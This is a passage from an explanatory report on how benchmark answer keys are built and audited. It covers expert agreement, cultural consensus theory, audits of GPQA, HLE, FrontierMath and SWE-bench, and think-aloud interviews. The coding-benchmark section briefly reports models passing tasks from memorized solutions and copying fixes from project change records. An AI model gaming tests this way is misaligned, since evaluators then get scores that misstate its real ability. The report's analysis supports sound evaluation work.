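When experts share more sources, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A developer who looked only at the agreement rate would think the panel was improving. Recruiting experts who trained in different places, and keeping them from conferring, makes the top row of the table more realistic. Adding a fourth expert from the same laboratory helps very little.

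### Estimating the key and the experts together

A majority vote counts every expert equally, although some know more than others. Developers could give more weight to experts with higher scores, but scoring them requires the answer key that the developers are trying to find. Anthropologists have the same problem when they ask people about local plants or illnesses without knowing either the answers or who knows them best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed cultural consensus theory, which uses the pattern of agreement between people to estimate the answers and each person's knowledge at the same time. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* describes this as recovering the lost answer key of a test from the answers of the people who took it.

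The theory assumes that the same answers are correct for everyone and that people answer independently, so they agree only because they know the answer or happen to guess alike. It also assumes that each person has a fixed competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to any question in the set. A person who doesn't know the answer guesses among the L options, so the probability of a correct answer is D + (1 − D)/L. With a competence of 0.7 and five options, that is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76.

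Two people, i and j, can give the same answer because both know it, because one knows and the other guesses right, or because both guess alike. Adding up these possibilities gives the share of questions on which they should match:

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

Solving for the product of the competences gives DᵢDⱼ = (M − 1/L) / (1 − 1/L), which is again chance-corrected agreement. The 0.73 from the earlier example is therefore an estimate of the product of the two experts' competences. If the experts are equally good, each has a competence of √0.73, or about 0.86, and chooses the right answer on about 89% of items.

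Agreement among three experts is enough to calculate each one's competence without an answer key. Suppose A and B agree on 79% of a set of four-option items, A and C on 65.5%, and B and C on 61%. Corrected for guessing, these rates become 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two rates that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's competence squared, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. A's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes B's 0.8 and C's 0.6. With more experts, there are more pairs than unknowns, so Romney and colleagues use factor analysis, a technique for finding common influences behind many correlations, to find the values that fit best.

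The competences then determine how much each vote counts. Suppose A answers 7 packs on the pen question, while B and C both answer 6. A is right on 92.5% of items, B on 85% and C on 70%. If 7 is correct, the probability of these three answers is 0.925 × 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.005. If 6 is correct, it is 0.025 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 0.015. The other options are much less likely, so the theory gives 6 a probability of about 75%. The correct answer is 7, but 75% is low enough to send the item to an adjudicator.

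Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. The estimates of competence, made without the key, correlated 0.93 with estimates based on the students' actual scores. The method also recovered the correct answer to every question but one, which it got wrong because most students believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. Even with only four students, two of whom did rather poorly, it recovered 37 of the 40 answers. In two multiple-choice university exams, the two kinds of estimate correlated 0.98 and 0.89.

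Romney and colleagues also describe a way to tell whether a single key exists. If everyone draws on the same knowledge, one underlying factor should account for most of the agreement. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, and the main factor accounted for 69% of the variation, against 8% for the next. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the two largest factors were almost equal, at 23% and 20%. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people shared no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicine. A benchmark developer who found this pattern among experts would have good reason not to write a key.

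The theory is harder to apply to benchmarks than to villages. It requires the same people to answer many questions, and *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that it cannot be applied to a single question. Benchmark items often go to two or three reviewers each, drawn from a changing pool. An expert's competence also varies between items when a benchmark spans several specialties. For benchmarks, the theory may be mainly useful for showing what an agreement figure implies about accuracy, and under what assumptions.

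### HEART-Bench, where experts nearly always agree

HEART-Bench tests whether a model can tell how a particular person would behave. Peng and colleagues created 11 fictional characters, each with a personality profile and 1,000 memories, and put them in 64 situations. Each item offers four responses to the same situation, one from the character in question and three from other characters. No outside fact makes the keyed response correct, so only the expert panel's judgment supports it.

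Models from three companies each drafted a response for every pairing of character and situation. Three researchers with at least five years' experience in personality assessment compared the drafts without knowing which model had written which. A draft became the answer key if all three researchers chose it and wanted no changes, which happened in only about a third of cases. A senior professor settled the rest by choosing, editing or rewriting a draft. The panel discarded 31 pairings as unsuitable, which left 673 items.

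Four experts who had taken no part in this work then audited 176 items, two for each combination of the 11 characters and eight stages of life. Three answered without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed response on 157 items (89.2%), and two of the three chose it on the other 19. The fourth reviewed those 19 and upheld the key every time, so the audit led to no changes.

The three experts together chose the keyed response 509 times out of 528 (96.4%). If each had that accuracy and their mistakes were independent, all three would be expected to choose the keyed response on about 158 of the 176 items, almost exactly the number observed. The disagreements therefore look like scattered slips rather than signs of a few bad items. The items outside the audit may still include keys it would have rejected. Because the audit rejected none in a random sample of 176, such keys make up, with 95%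 confidence, less than about 1.7% of the benchmark, or 11 items.

The audit has two limitations. The fourth expert compared the keyed response with the alternatives and so apparently knew which one it was, which means those 19 decisions were approvals rather than blind answers. The auditors also had an easier task than the researchers who built the key. They had to distinguish a character's response from those of other characters, while the researchers had to pick the best of three responses written for the same character and often disagreed. The auditors' agreement supports the claim that the keyed response fits better than the other options, which is all a multiple-choice item needs, but it doesn't establish that the character would act that way.

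Peng and colleagues also gave 150 items to four psychology students, who received the same information as the models and did not see the personality profiles. The students averaged 80.8%, compared with 64.0% for the best model. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, which under cultural consensus theory implies a competence of about 0.75 and an accuracy of 81%, almost exactly what they scored. Taking the most popular answer to each item raised their accuracy to 91.3%, close to the 92.8% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A real group can evidently achieve most of the theoretical gain, at least when its members work alone. The students' scores may be slightly inflated, because the keyed response to one item can appear as a wrong option in another, and they could compare the two.

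### GPQA, where experts often miss the key

Researchers at New York University and Anthropic released GPQA in 2023 as a test that people could not pass by searching the web. According to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. According to labindex, an online index of benchmarks, experts who had or were pursuing doctorates in a question's field chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, while skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted web access, chose it 34% of the time. Corrected for guessing among the four options, these figures are 53% and 12%.

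An accuracy of 65% leaves it unclear how many keys are wrong or debatable. The developers discounted the clear mistakes that experts recognized in retrospect, which raised the figure to 74%. This is an estimate of objectivity, meaning the share of questions whose keyed answer a second expert either reaches or comes to accept. The added nine points depend on experts who already knew the intended answer, so they deserve less weight than the 65%. The remaining 26% of the keys are not necessarily wrong, because an expert can fail to solve a hard question and also fail to see why, particularly if it concerns a different specialty within the field.

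The results for non-experts show that the questions are hard, but they are not evidence that the keys are right, because people also do badly on easy items that are miskeyed. If developers discard the items that non-experts can answer, they mostly discard correctly keyed ones. For example, if 5 of 100 draft items are miskeyed and the filter removes 40 correctly keyed items, the share of miskeyed items rises from 5% to 8.3%. A test that screens for difficulty therefore needs a particularly careful check of its key.

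GPQA no longer challenges the best models. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The experts who checked these questions scored 81.3% on them, while labindex listed the top models at 93% to 94% by June 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, so differences between models at that level may reflect the faulty questions more than ability in science.

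### Three biology tests, where most experts miss the key

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed over 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. They had nearly six years of graduate-level research experience on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The published version had 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

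To get a human reference score, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the areas in which they considered themselves strongest. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), these experts had not written or reviewed the questions they received. This matters because reviewers who have helped decide which questions to keep will do unusually well on them. The experts could also use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered.

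According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) is one of several later tests that SecureBio keeps private, so outsiders cannot inspect its questions or answer key. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent results for the HPCT and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT). Specialists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the MBCT's 200 questions on routine laboratory knowledge.

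| Test | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3, 2025) |
| HPCT | 31% | 48.3% to 61% (13 open models, 2026) |
| MBCT | about 33% | 43.2% to 59.3% (13 open models, 2026) |

All 13 models match the HPCT and MBCT answer keys more often than the experts do. Reflection used a 279-question version of VCT, so new scores on it are not strictly comparable with those from 2025.

The marking rule partly explains the low expert scores. Each MBCT question presents between four and ten statements, and Reflection gives credit only to a model that selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. SecureBio presumably marked its experts in the same way, since the comparison would otherwise make little sense. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, gets all five right only 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% of the time. An expert could therefore agree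 with most of the key and still score 22%. For the same reason, this score is not comparable with the 65% on GPQA, where a guesser gets a quarter of the answers right.

Most experts do not reproduce most of the answer keys in their own areas, which raises the question of what makes those keys correct. SecureBio answers that each key records the consensus of a few virologists about the right way to solve a problem, and that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than expected. Practical knowledge in virology is scattered among specialists, and researchers who get stuck usually consult several colleagues. SecureBio suggests that leading models do well because their training data contain the pooled knowledge of many experts.

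This explanation is plausible, and the model scores partly support it. If a large share of the keys were arbitrary, no model could match 61% of them under such a strict rule unless it had seen the answers, and the test is private. So the keys must reflect something the models learned elsewhere, though not necessarily the truth, because a model that has learned a common misconception will give the same answer as an author who holds it.

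Letting experts work in groups would be a better test. In the five-statement example, three experts voting on each statement would judge it correctly 83% of the time and get all five right 40% of the time, close to o3's score. If real groups improved that much, SecureBio's explanation would look right. If they stayed near 22%, the keys might reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant for such a study.

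Laboratory results may also support some answers, independently of votes. The contributors took their questions from problems they had met in the laboratory, and some presumably found out what fixed the problem. A rationale based on that result is stronger evidence than one that appeals to experience. SecureBio describes its review as double-blind but does not say whether reviewers answered the questions before they saw the key, so it is difficult to judge how independent the consensus behind each key was.

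### Questions that consensus cannot settle

Experts disagree on some questions because the field itself is divided. If an adjudicator chooses one side's answer for the key, a model that gives the other side's answer loses marks. Developers can instead drop such items or accept more than one answer. Some versions of cultural consensus theory estimate several sets of answers instead of one, and *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on one of these versions to study disagreement about how AI should behave. This approach can show that experts fall into camps, but not which camp is right.

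Answer keys can also go out of date. A panel of astronomers in 2005 would have agreed that the solar system has nine planets, but a year later the official number was eight. A larger panel would not have prevented this. The best developers can do is date the key and have experts review it again when the field changes. A key can also be outdated on the day the benchmark is released if the experts have not followed recent work.

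Errors that a whole group shares are the hardest to find because they produce the agreement that developers look for. Polio is contagious, but 17 of the 24 people in the Guatemalan study classed it as not contagious. Romney and colleagues report that their method classified every disease in the set with more than 99.99% confidence. The result correctly records what people in the town believed, which is what an anthropologist wants, but it would be wrong as a medical answer key.

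Whether expert agreement is enough to establish an answer key depends on what the key is supposed to contain. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), a study of language models and cultural values, calculates its consensus answers by giving more weight to the people who agree most with the rest. That makes sense for a question about what a group believes, because a group cannot be wrong about its own beliefs in the way experts can be wrong about a fact. HEART-Bench is similar, because there is no fact about a fictional character beyond what informed readers conclude. In virology or physics, every expert on a panel can be wrong. SecureBio has seen a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differ from its keys, and another vote among similar experts would not show which is correct. Settling that requires repeating the calculation, checking the original sources or running the experiment.

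## Why expert-reviewed answer keys still contain errors

Reviewers of large benchmarks rarely have much time to repeat calculations or trace sources. Between July 2025 and July 2026, several groups rechecked the items in well-known benchmarks that experts had already reviewed. They found faults in between a sixth and nearly half of the items, depending on the benchmark and on what they counted as a fault.

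### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released in early 2025. The organizers wanted a much harder test than MMLU, on which the best models already scored over 90%. They describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. They supplied an answer and a rationale with each question.

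Before a question reached any reviewer, several leading models tried to answer it. It went forward only if they failed or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than guessing. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements. About 6,000 candidates remained after this round. In a second round, organizers and reviewers chose the final set from the questions with good ratings.

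Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not have to verify a question's whole rationale if this would take more than five minutes. Questions that every leading model gets wrong will often take longer than that to verify, so the exemption probably covered many of the items that most needed checking. The reviewers also saw the question writer's rationale, so they were approving an answer rather than working it out themselves.

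### How a filter for hard questions concentrates errors

Like GPQA's screening for difficulty, HLE's filter removes mostly correctly keyed questions, which raises the miskeyed share of those left. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) are miskeyed, and the models fail 20% of the correctly keyed questions and 95% of the miskeyed ones. The second rate is higher because a model is marked correct on a miskeyed question only if it makes the same mistake as the question's author. The filter then keeps 190 correctly keyed questions and, on average, 47.5 miskeyed ones, so the miskeyed share rises from 5% to 20% (47.5 / 237.5).

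In general, if e is the share of submitted items that are miskeyed, and models fail a share m of the miskeyed items and a share s of the sound ones, then

miskeyed share after the filter = em / (em + (1 − e)s).

The table keeps e at 5% and m at 95% and shows what happens as the models get better at the sound items.

| Sound items that models fail | Items kept out of 1,000 | Miskeyed share of those kept |
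|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 523 | 9% |
| 20% | about 238 | 20% |
| 5% | 95 | 50% |
| 1% | 57 | 83% |

The same filter therefore does more damage with stronger models, unless contributors' questions get harder at the same pace.

The models failed on about 19% of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to HLE, and only those questions passed the filter. If 95% of the miskeyed questions also passed, the filter multiplied their share by about five (0.95 / 0.19). This estimate is rough because the attempts probably include several versions of the same question. Rewording a question until the models fail also risks making it ambiguous, since models can fail on ambiguous questions as well as hard ones.

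Expert review after the filter has to undo this effect. In the example, reviewers would have to catch 79% of the miskeyed questions, without rejecting any sound ones, to bring the miskeyed share back down to 5%.

### Comparing the answers with published research

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, found HLE's biology and chemistry questions puzzling when it tested its agents on them. These subjects, including medicine, make up 18% of the benchmark, or about 450 questions. Experts in both fields rechecked the text-only questions using FutureHouse's own tools, and counted an answer as faulty if peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted it. In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that 29% of the answers were faulty (95% confidence interval ±3.7 percentage points).

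One question is about how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, but FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard as allowing one hour for vials and requiring immediate use of ampules, and an independent expert agreed. Another question is about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the key gives oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson and predict that it would be a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases omit it. FutureHouse blamed the requirement that questions stump models, which it believes encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers.

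A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that a key is wrong. HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research, so a contributor may occasionally have been right when the published work was wrong. Conversely, a wrong answer on an obscure point may go uncontradicted because nobody has published on it.

The organizers, Phan and colleagues, ran their own checks and estimated the rate of expert disagreement with the key at 15.4% for the whole benchmark and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. They calculated that the 18% would rise to 25% if one expert's objection were enough to count an item as wrong, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Since 25% is just below FutureHouse's interval, most of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many objections each group required.

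Phan and colleagues reply that such disagreement is normal in benchmarks this difficult, and that physicians, for example, often disagree about complex questions. This may be true, but HLE's submission rules required specific, unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. An item on which experts legitimately disagree does not meet that standard, even if its key is correct.

### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

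In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed every item in HLE. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and rationale. Several AI models then attempted each item eight times, which showed where their answers differed from the key. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and passed 668 items unchanged.

For items that seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, and models generated further suggestions. The in-house experts chose or combined these proposals to produce 1,143 revised items, preserving what each item was meant to test. The team put the remaining 689 items in an "uncertain" group because it could not establish whether they were valid.

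The 27% figure understates how much of HLE was sound. Some revisions corrected only the rationale, which has no effect on scores. Many uncertain items come from physics, engineering and the humanities, where the team often could not reach a verdict, so the number of such items depends partly on which experts the team had.

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only items before and after the corrections, and also reported scores for only the items whose question or answer they had changed. These scores allow a better estimate of how many faults mattered.

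| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
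| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Dividing a model's gain on all items by its gain on the changed items gives the share of items that were changed, assuming its scores on the other items stayed the same. For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 7.8 divided by 29.9, or 26%. The share is also 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So the team changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items. This is more than the organizers' 15.4%, but some changes may have been clarifications that the organizers' experts would have considered unnecessary.

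The same arithmetic suggests that the corrected items are easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 answers 43% of the corrected items correctly, compared with about 24% of the unchanged ones, and GPT-5.2 answers 52% and about 40%. The selection effect would explain this, because HLE accepted correctly keyed items only if they were hard but could accept easy items if they were miskeyed. But the team also consulted models' answers when correcting items, so some new keys may be closer to the answers models tend to give. The team's results cannot separate these explanations.

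Faulty keys also make models look overconfident, because a model that is confident in a correct answer is marked wrong. HLE's organizers had reported a large gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, and took it as a sign that models fail to recognize the limits of their knowledge. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of that gap, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed items but only from 45 to 36 on all items, so most of the overconfidence remains.

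Some corrections are open to dispute. One item concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 1, because computer chips round slightly differently when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory implies. An engineer could defend the original answer, so it might have been better to specify in the question whether rounding counts.

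### FrontierMath, where checking takes hours

Checking an answer key properly can take as long as solving the problem, even in mathematics, where keys should be easiest to establish because a proof can settle the answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. A typical one takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

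In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real and had people review them. The new version, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The 147 faulty problems were therefore 42% of the original 350. This is more than the AI-assisted review flagged, though the two counts may not use the same definition of an error.

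Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, without breaking them down by type. In a benchmark that marks only the final answer, a mistake in one term is enough to make the key wrong. If all 147 errors had made the key wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 58% on the original version. All models scored higher on the corrected version, and Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on the hardest. The ranking of the models stayed similar, so the original scores were a roughly correct guide to which model was best at mathematics, but they considerably understated how much difficult mathematics the best models could do.

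### In coding tasks, the tests are the key

A programming task seldom has a single correct solution, so its developers cannot list the answer as they would for the pen question. Instead, their answer key is a set of tests that the model does not see, and the model's code counts as correct if it passes them all.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real repairs to 12 open-source Python programs. The model gets a description of the problem and the program as it was before the repair. One set of tests checks that the problem is gone, and another checks that everything else still works. The programmers who made the original repair wrote both sets to check their own solution, not every solution someone else might find.

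OpenAI knew about this weakness. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers judging each task independently. The 500 tasks kept after this review became SWE-bench Verified. Yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the review missed many faults. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team confirmed any problem they found. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

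In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels stating what kind of data a program expects. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. For example, the programmers who repaired a function called `nthroot_mod` fixed three problems at once. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. The other seven tasks had various other faults.

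The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized which version of the software introduced the setting. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. A faulty key can therefore also raise the scores of models that have seen the solution.

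OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

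Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but if the 27% to 34% counted as broken were all impossible, no score could exceed 73%. Part of the explanation is that some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. By the engineers' count, another quarter of the benchmark was broken in other ways, so models must also have passed some tests that a correct solution could easily fail. They may have guessed what those tests required or found it elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

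### Kinds of error

The audits use different labels for faults. Zhai and colleagues use 19 labels, ten of which concern the rationale. The faults that can change a score fall into five broad kinds, which the table illustrates with the pen question and coding tasks.

| Fault | In the pen question | In a coding task | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key says 6 packs | The tests contradict the description | Correct answers lose marks |
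| Ambiguity | The shop might also sell single pens | The description fits two designs, and the tests accept one | Marks depend on the reading a model chooses |
| Missing information | The question omits the pack size | The tests check features that nobody requested | Marks depend on guessing or remembering |
| Over-strict grading | The program rejects "seven packs" | The tests require a particular function name | Correct answers lose marks |
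| Over-lenient grading | The program accepts any answer containing a 7, such as 6.7 | The tests miss half of the requested repair | Wrong answers gain marks |

In each of the five subjects where Zhai and colleagues repaired exam questions, roughly 70% to 97% of the faults in the answers were plainly incorrect answers, far more than were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. The faults in the questions themselves varied more. In computer science, 95% were errors of notation or terminology that obscured the meaning, while in physics the most common fault was an ambiguous or contradictory statement. In SWE-bench Verified, the main problem was overly strict tests, followed by missing information.

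The remedy depends on the kind of fault. Experts can correct a wrong answer key without changing the question, and answering the question without seeing the key is a good way to find the error. Over-strict grading is harder to find this way, because an engineer who reads a task description and a matching test may see nothing wrong. The fault appears only when someone writes a different solution that works but fails the test. That may be why three reviewers per task missed so many of these faults in 2024, and why examining models' failed attempts later helped.

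### Why rankings can survive large corrections

Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's items have wrong answer keys, and no model gets credit on them. If model A solves 60% of the correctly keyed items and model B solves 50%, they score 48% and 40% overall. If the keys are then corrected and each model does as well on those items as on the rest, the scores rise by 12 and 10 points, to 60% and 50%. A is still ahead because the errors had lowered both scores by the same proportion.

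To overtake A, B would have to beat it by more than 40 points on the corrected items, because these carry only a quarter of the weight of the rest. If A led by only one point on the sound items, B would need an advantage of just over four points. Corrections are therefore most likely to reorder models whose scores were already close.

HLE fits this pattern. On all items, the seven models in the table kept their order, except that two tied models separated. GPT-5.2 gained about two points more than Gemini 3 Pro, but this only narrowed the gap between them from seven points to five. On the changed items alone, where unchanged items did not dilute the effect, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

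The argument fails if errors affect some models more than others. Tests that reward remembering the original repair favor models that saw it in training. A filter like HLE's disadvantages the models used in it, because the benchmark then contains the questions those models got wrong. The ranking of the top models can also change easily, as it did when Balepur and colleagues removed badly written items.

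Errors also occur in benchmarks that accepted questions whether or not models could answer them. In 2024, Gema and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU by hand and released the result as MMLU-Redux. Zhai and colleagues cite that work as evidence that faulty items can affect rankings. Even when the rankings stay the same, many uses of a score depend on its level, such as comparing a model with human experts or deciding whether it has crossed a safety threshold.

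### How far to trust the audits

The auditors had interests of their own. OpenAI and Alibaba audited tests used to compare their models with rivals, OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, and FutureHouse used the kind of tool it develops. But there is little sign that these interests distorted the results. In the HLE audit, the corrections raised the score of Alibaba's model by 8.2 points, less than most rival models gained.

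All the audits since 2025 except the one of SWE-bench Verified relied partly on AI reviewers. A model that helps check a key may make the same mistakes as the models later tested on it. If it also influences the new answers, those models' scores will rise because the key repeats their mistakes. Zhai and colleagues tried to limit this by treating models' answers only as a signal and leaving decisions to experts. AI reviewers do not necessarily exaggerate the number of faults, since OpenAI's agents found fewer broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro than its engineers did.

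The way tasks are selected can also influence reviewers. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro judged the tasks before seeing the automated analysis, but they received only tasks that a filter had already flagged, so they had reason to expect faults.

Which tasks the auditors examined matters more. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model often failed. This efficiently finds keys that reject good solutions, but it misses tests that accept bad ones, because models do well on those tasks. Corrections from such a search will nearly always raise scores. In SWE-Bench Pro, the filter was also meant to catch lenient tests, but the 445 tasks it did not flag received no deeper review. OpenAI could have estimated how many faults it missed by having the engineers review a random sample of these tasks. If 5 out of 100 had been broken, the benchmark would probably contain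 about 22 more broken tasks than the audit found.

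## Think-aloud interviews with people, and reasoning traces from models

Even when the answer key is correct, a test taker can reach the right answer without the ability the item is meant to test. Developers of tests for people check for this with think-aloud interviews, in which a person says what they are thinking as they solve an item. The developers compare the person's steps with the ones they had in mind when they wrote the item. The results are evidence about response processes, one of the five sources of validity evidence in the American testing standards.

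### How developers run the interviews

Developers recruit people like those who will take the test, from weak to strong. Interviews with strong solvers show whether the intended reasoning leads to the right answer, and weaker solvers reveal more misreadings and shortcuts. *Development of the Biological Variation In Experimental Design And Analysis (BioVEDA) assessment* describes interviews with 20 volunteers from a first-semester biology course, held to find out whether students chose answers by the intended thinking or from clues such as the phrasing.

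Twenty interviews are enough to find common problems. If a share q of test takers use some shortcut, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees uses it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one person in ten uses a shortcut, 20 interviews have an 88% chance of including at least one person who uses it. If one in twenty uses it, the chance is 64%. Volunteers are not a random sample, and if the weakest students stay away, the real chances may be lower. Twenty people are also too few to estimate accurately how common a shortcut is.

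Most people have never narrated their own thinking, so the session starts with practice on another problem. The interviewer then presents the items one at a time, records everything and says very little. If the person falls silent, the interviewer gives only a neutral reminder, such as "Please tell me what you are thinking." In *Problem‐solving strategies used in anatomical multiple‐choice questions*, ten students did a practice activity and then talked through questions for 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers transcribed the sessions and used them to check the questions before collecting 82 written reports by questionnaire. Written reports are easier to collect, but they give people time to tidy up their reasoning.

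Once the person has answered, the interviewer can ask more direct questions, such as what they took "packs" to mean, whether they considered the other options, and whether they had seen the question before. Some researchers collect the whole report at this stage. *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning* did this after participants had finished the items, so that talking would not interfere with quick, intuitive answers. The drawback is that these reports depend on memory.

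Next, the developers code the transcripts. For each item, they list the intended and unintended routes to an answer, preferably before reading any transcripts. Two people then independently assign each transcript to a route. Their agreement needs the same correction for chance as agreement between experts. Coders also need a category for transcripts that contain too little to classify, so that they don't have to guess.

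Finally, the developers revise the items. *Psychometric assessment of the Post-Secondary Student Stressors Index (PSSI)* describes how a researcher held 11 interviews about a student stress questionnaire, gave each problem a code such as unclear wording, and corrected the questionnaire after every interview. Decisions about removing items were left until the end. With this approach, later interviews test the revised wording, but the answers no longer all refer to the same items. Developers can also use interviews to compare two designs. In *Testing that Makes You Think*, researchers had 16 medical and nursing students think aloud to find out whether more plausible wrong options change how people process a question.

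### Four ways to answer the pen question

In the pen question, Maya needs 40 pens, which are sold in packs of six, and the person chooses whether she must buy 6, 6.67, 7 or 8 packs. The intended reasoning is that six packs are too few and that nobody can buy part of a pack. A person can reach a right or wrong answer through this reasoning or some other reasoning, and the table gives an invented example of each of the four combinations.

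| Answer | Intended route | Unintended route |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Six packs make 36. She's four short, so she needs a seventh." | "40 divided by 6 is 6.67, and that rounds to 7." |
| Wrong | "Six packs make 32. She's eight short, so she needs two more. That's 8." | "40 divided by 6 is 6.67, and there it is in the list." |

The score is misleading in two of the four cases. Someone who rounds 6.67 to the nearest whole number gets a mark without thinking about packs, and someone who understands the problem loses a mark by miscalculating six times six. In the other two cases, the score reflects whether the person could interpret the calculation, as the developers hope it will.

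Suppose that, of 20 people interviewed, nine get the right answer by reasoning as intended, five get it by rounding, two reason as intended but miscalculate, and four pick 6.67. The score is 70% (14 of 20), but only 55% (11 people) reasoned as intended, and over a third of the right answers came from rounding. If the developers change 40 pens to 38, ordinary rounding no longer gives the right answer, so the five who rounded lose the mark. The two who miscalculated may gain it. If they think six packs hold 32 pens, they need six more, so they add one pack and correctly answer 7. The score would then be 55%, the same as the share who reasoned as intended. Other arithmetic mistakes could still lead to wrong answers, so the developers could allow calculators if arithmetic is not part of the construct.

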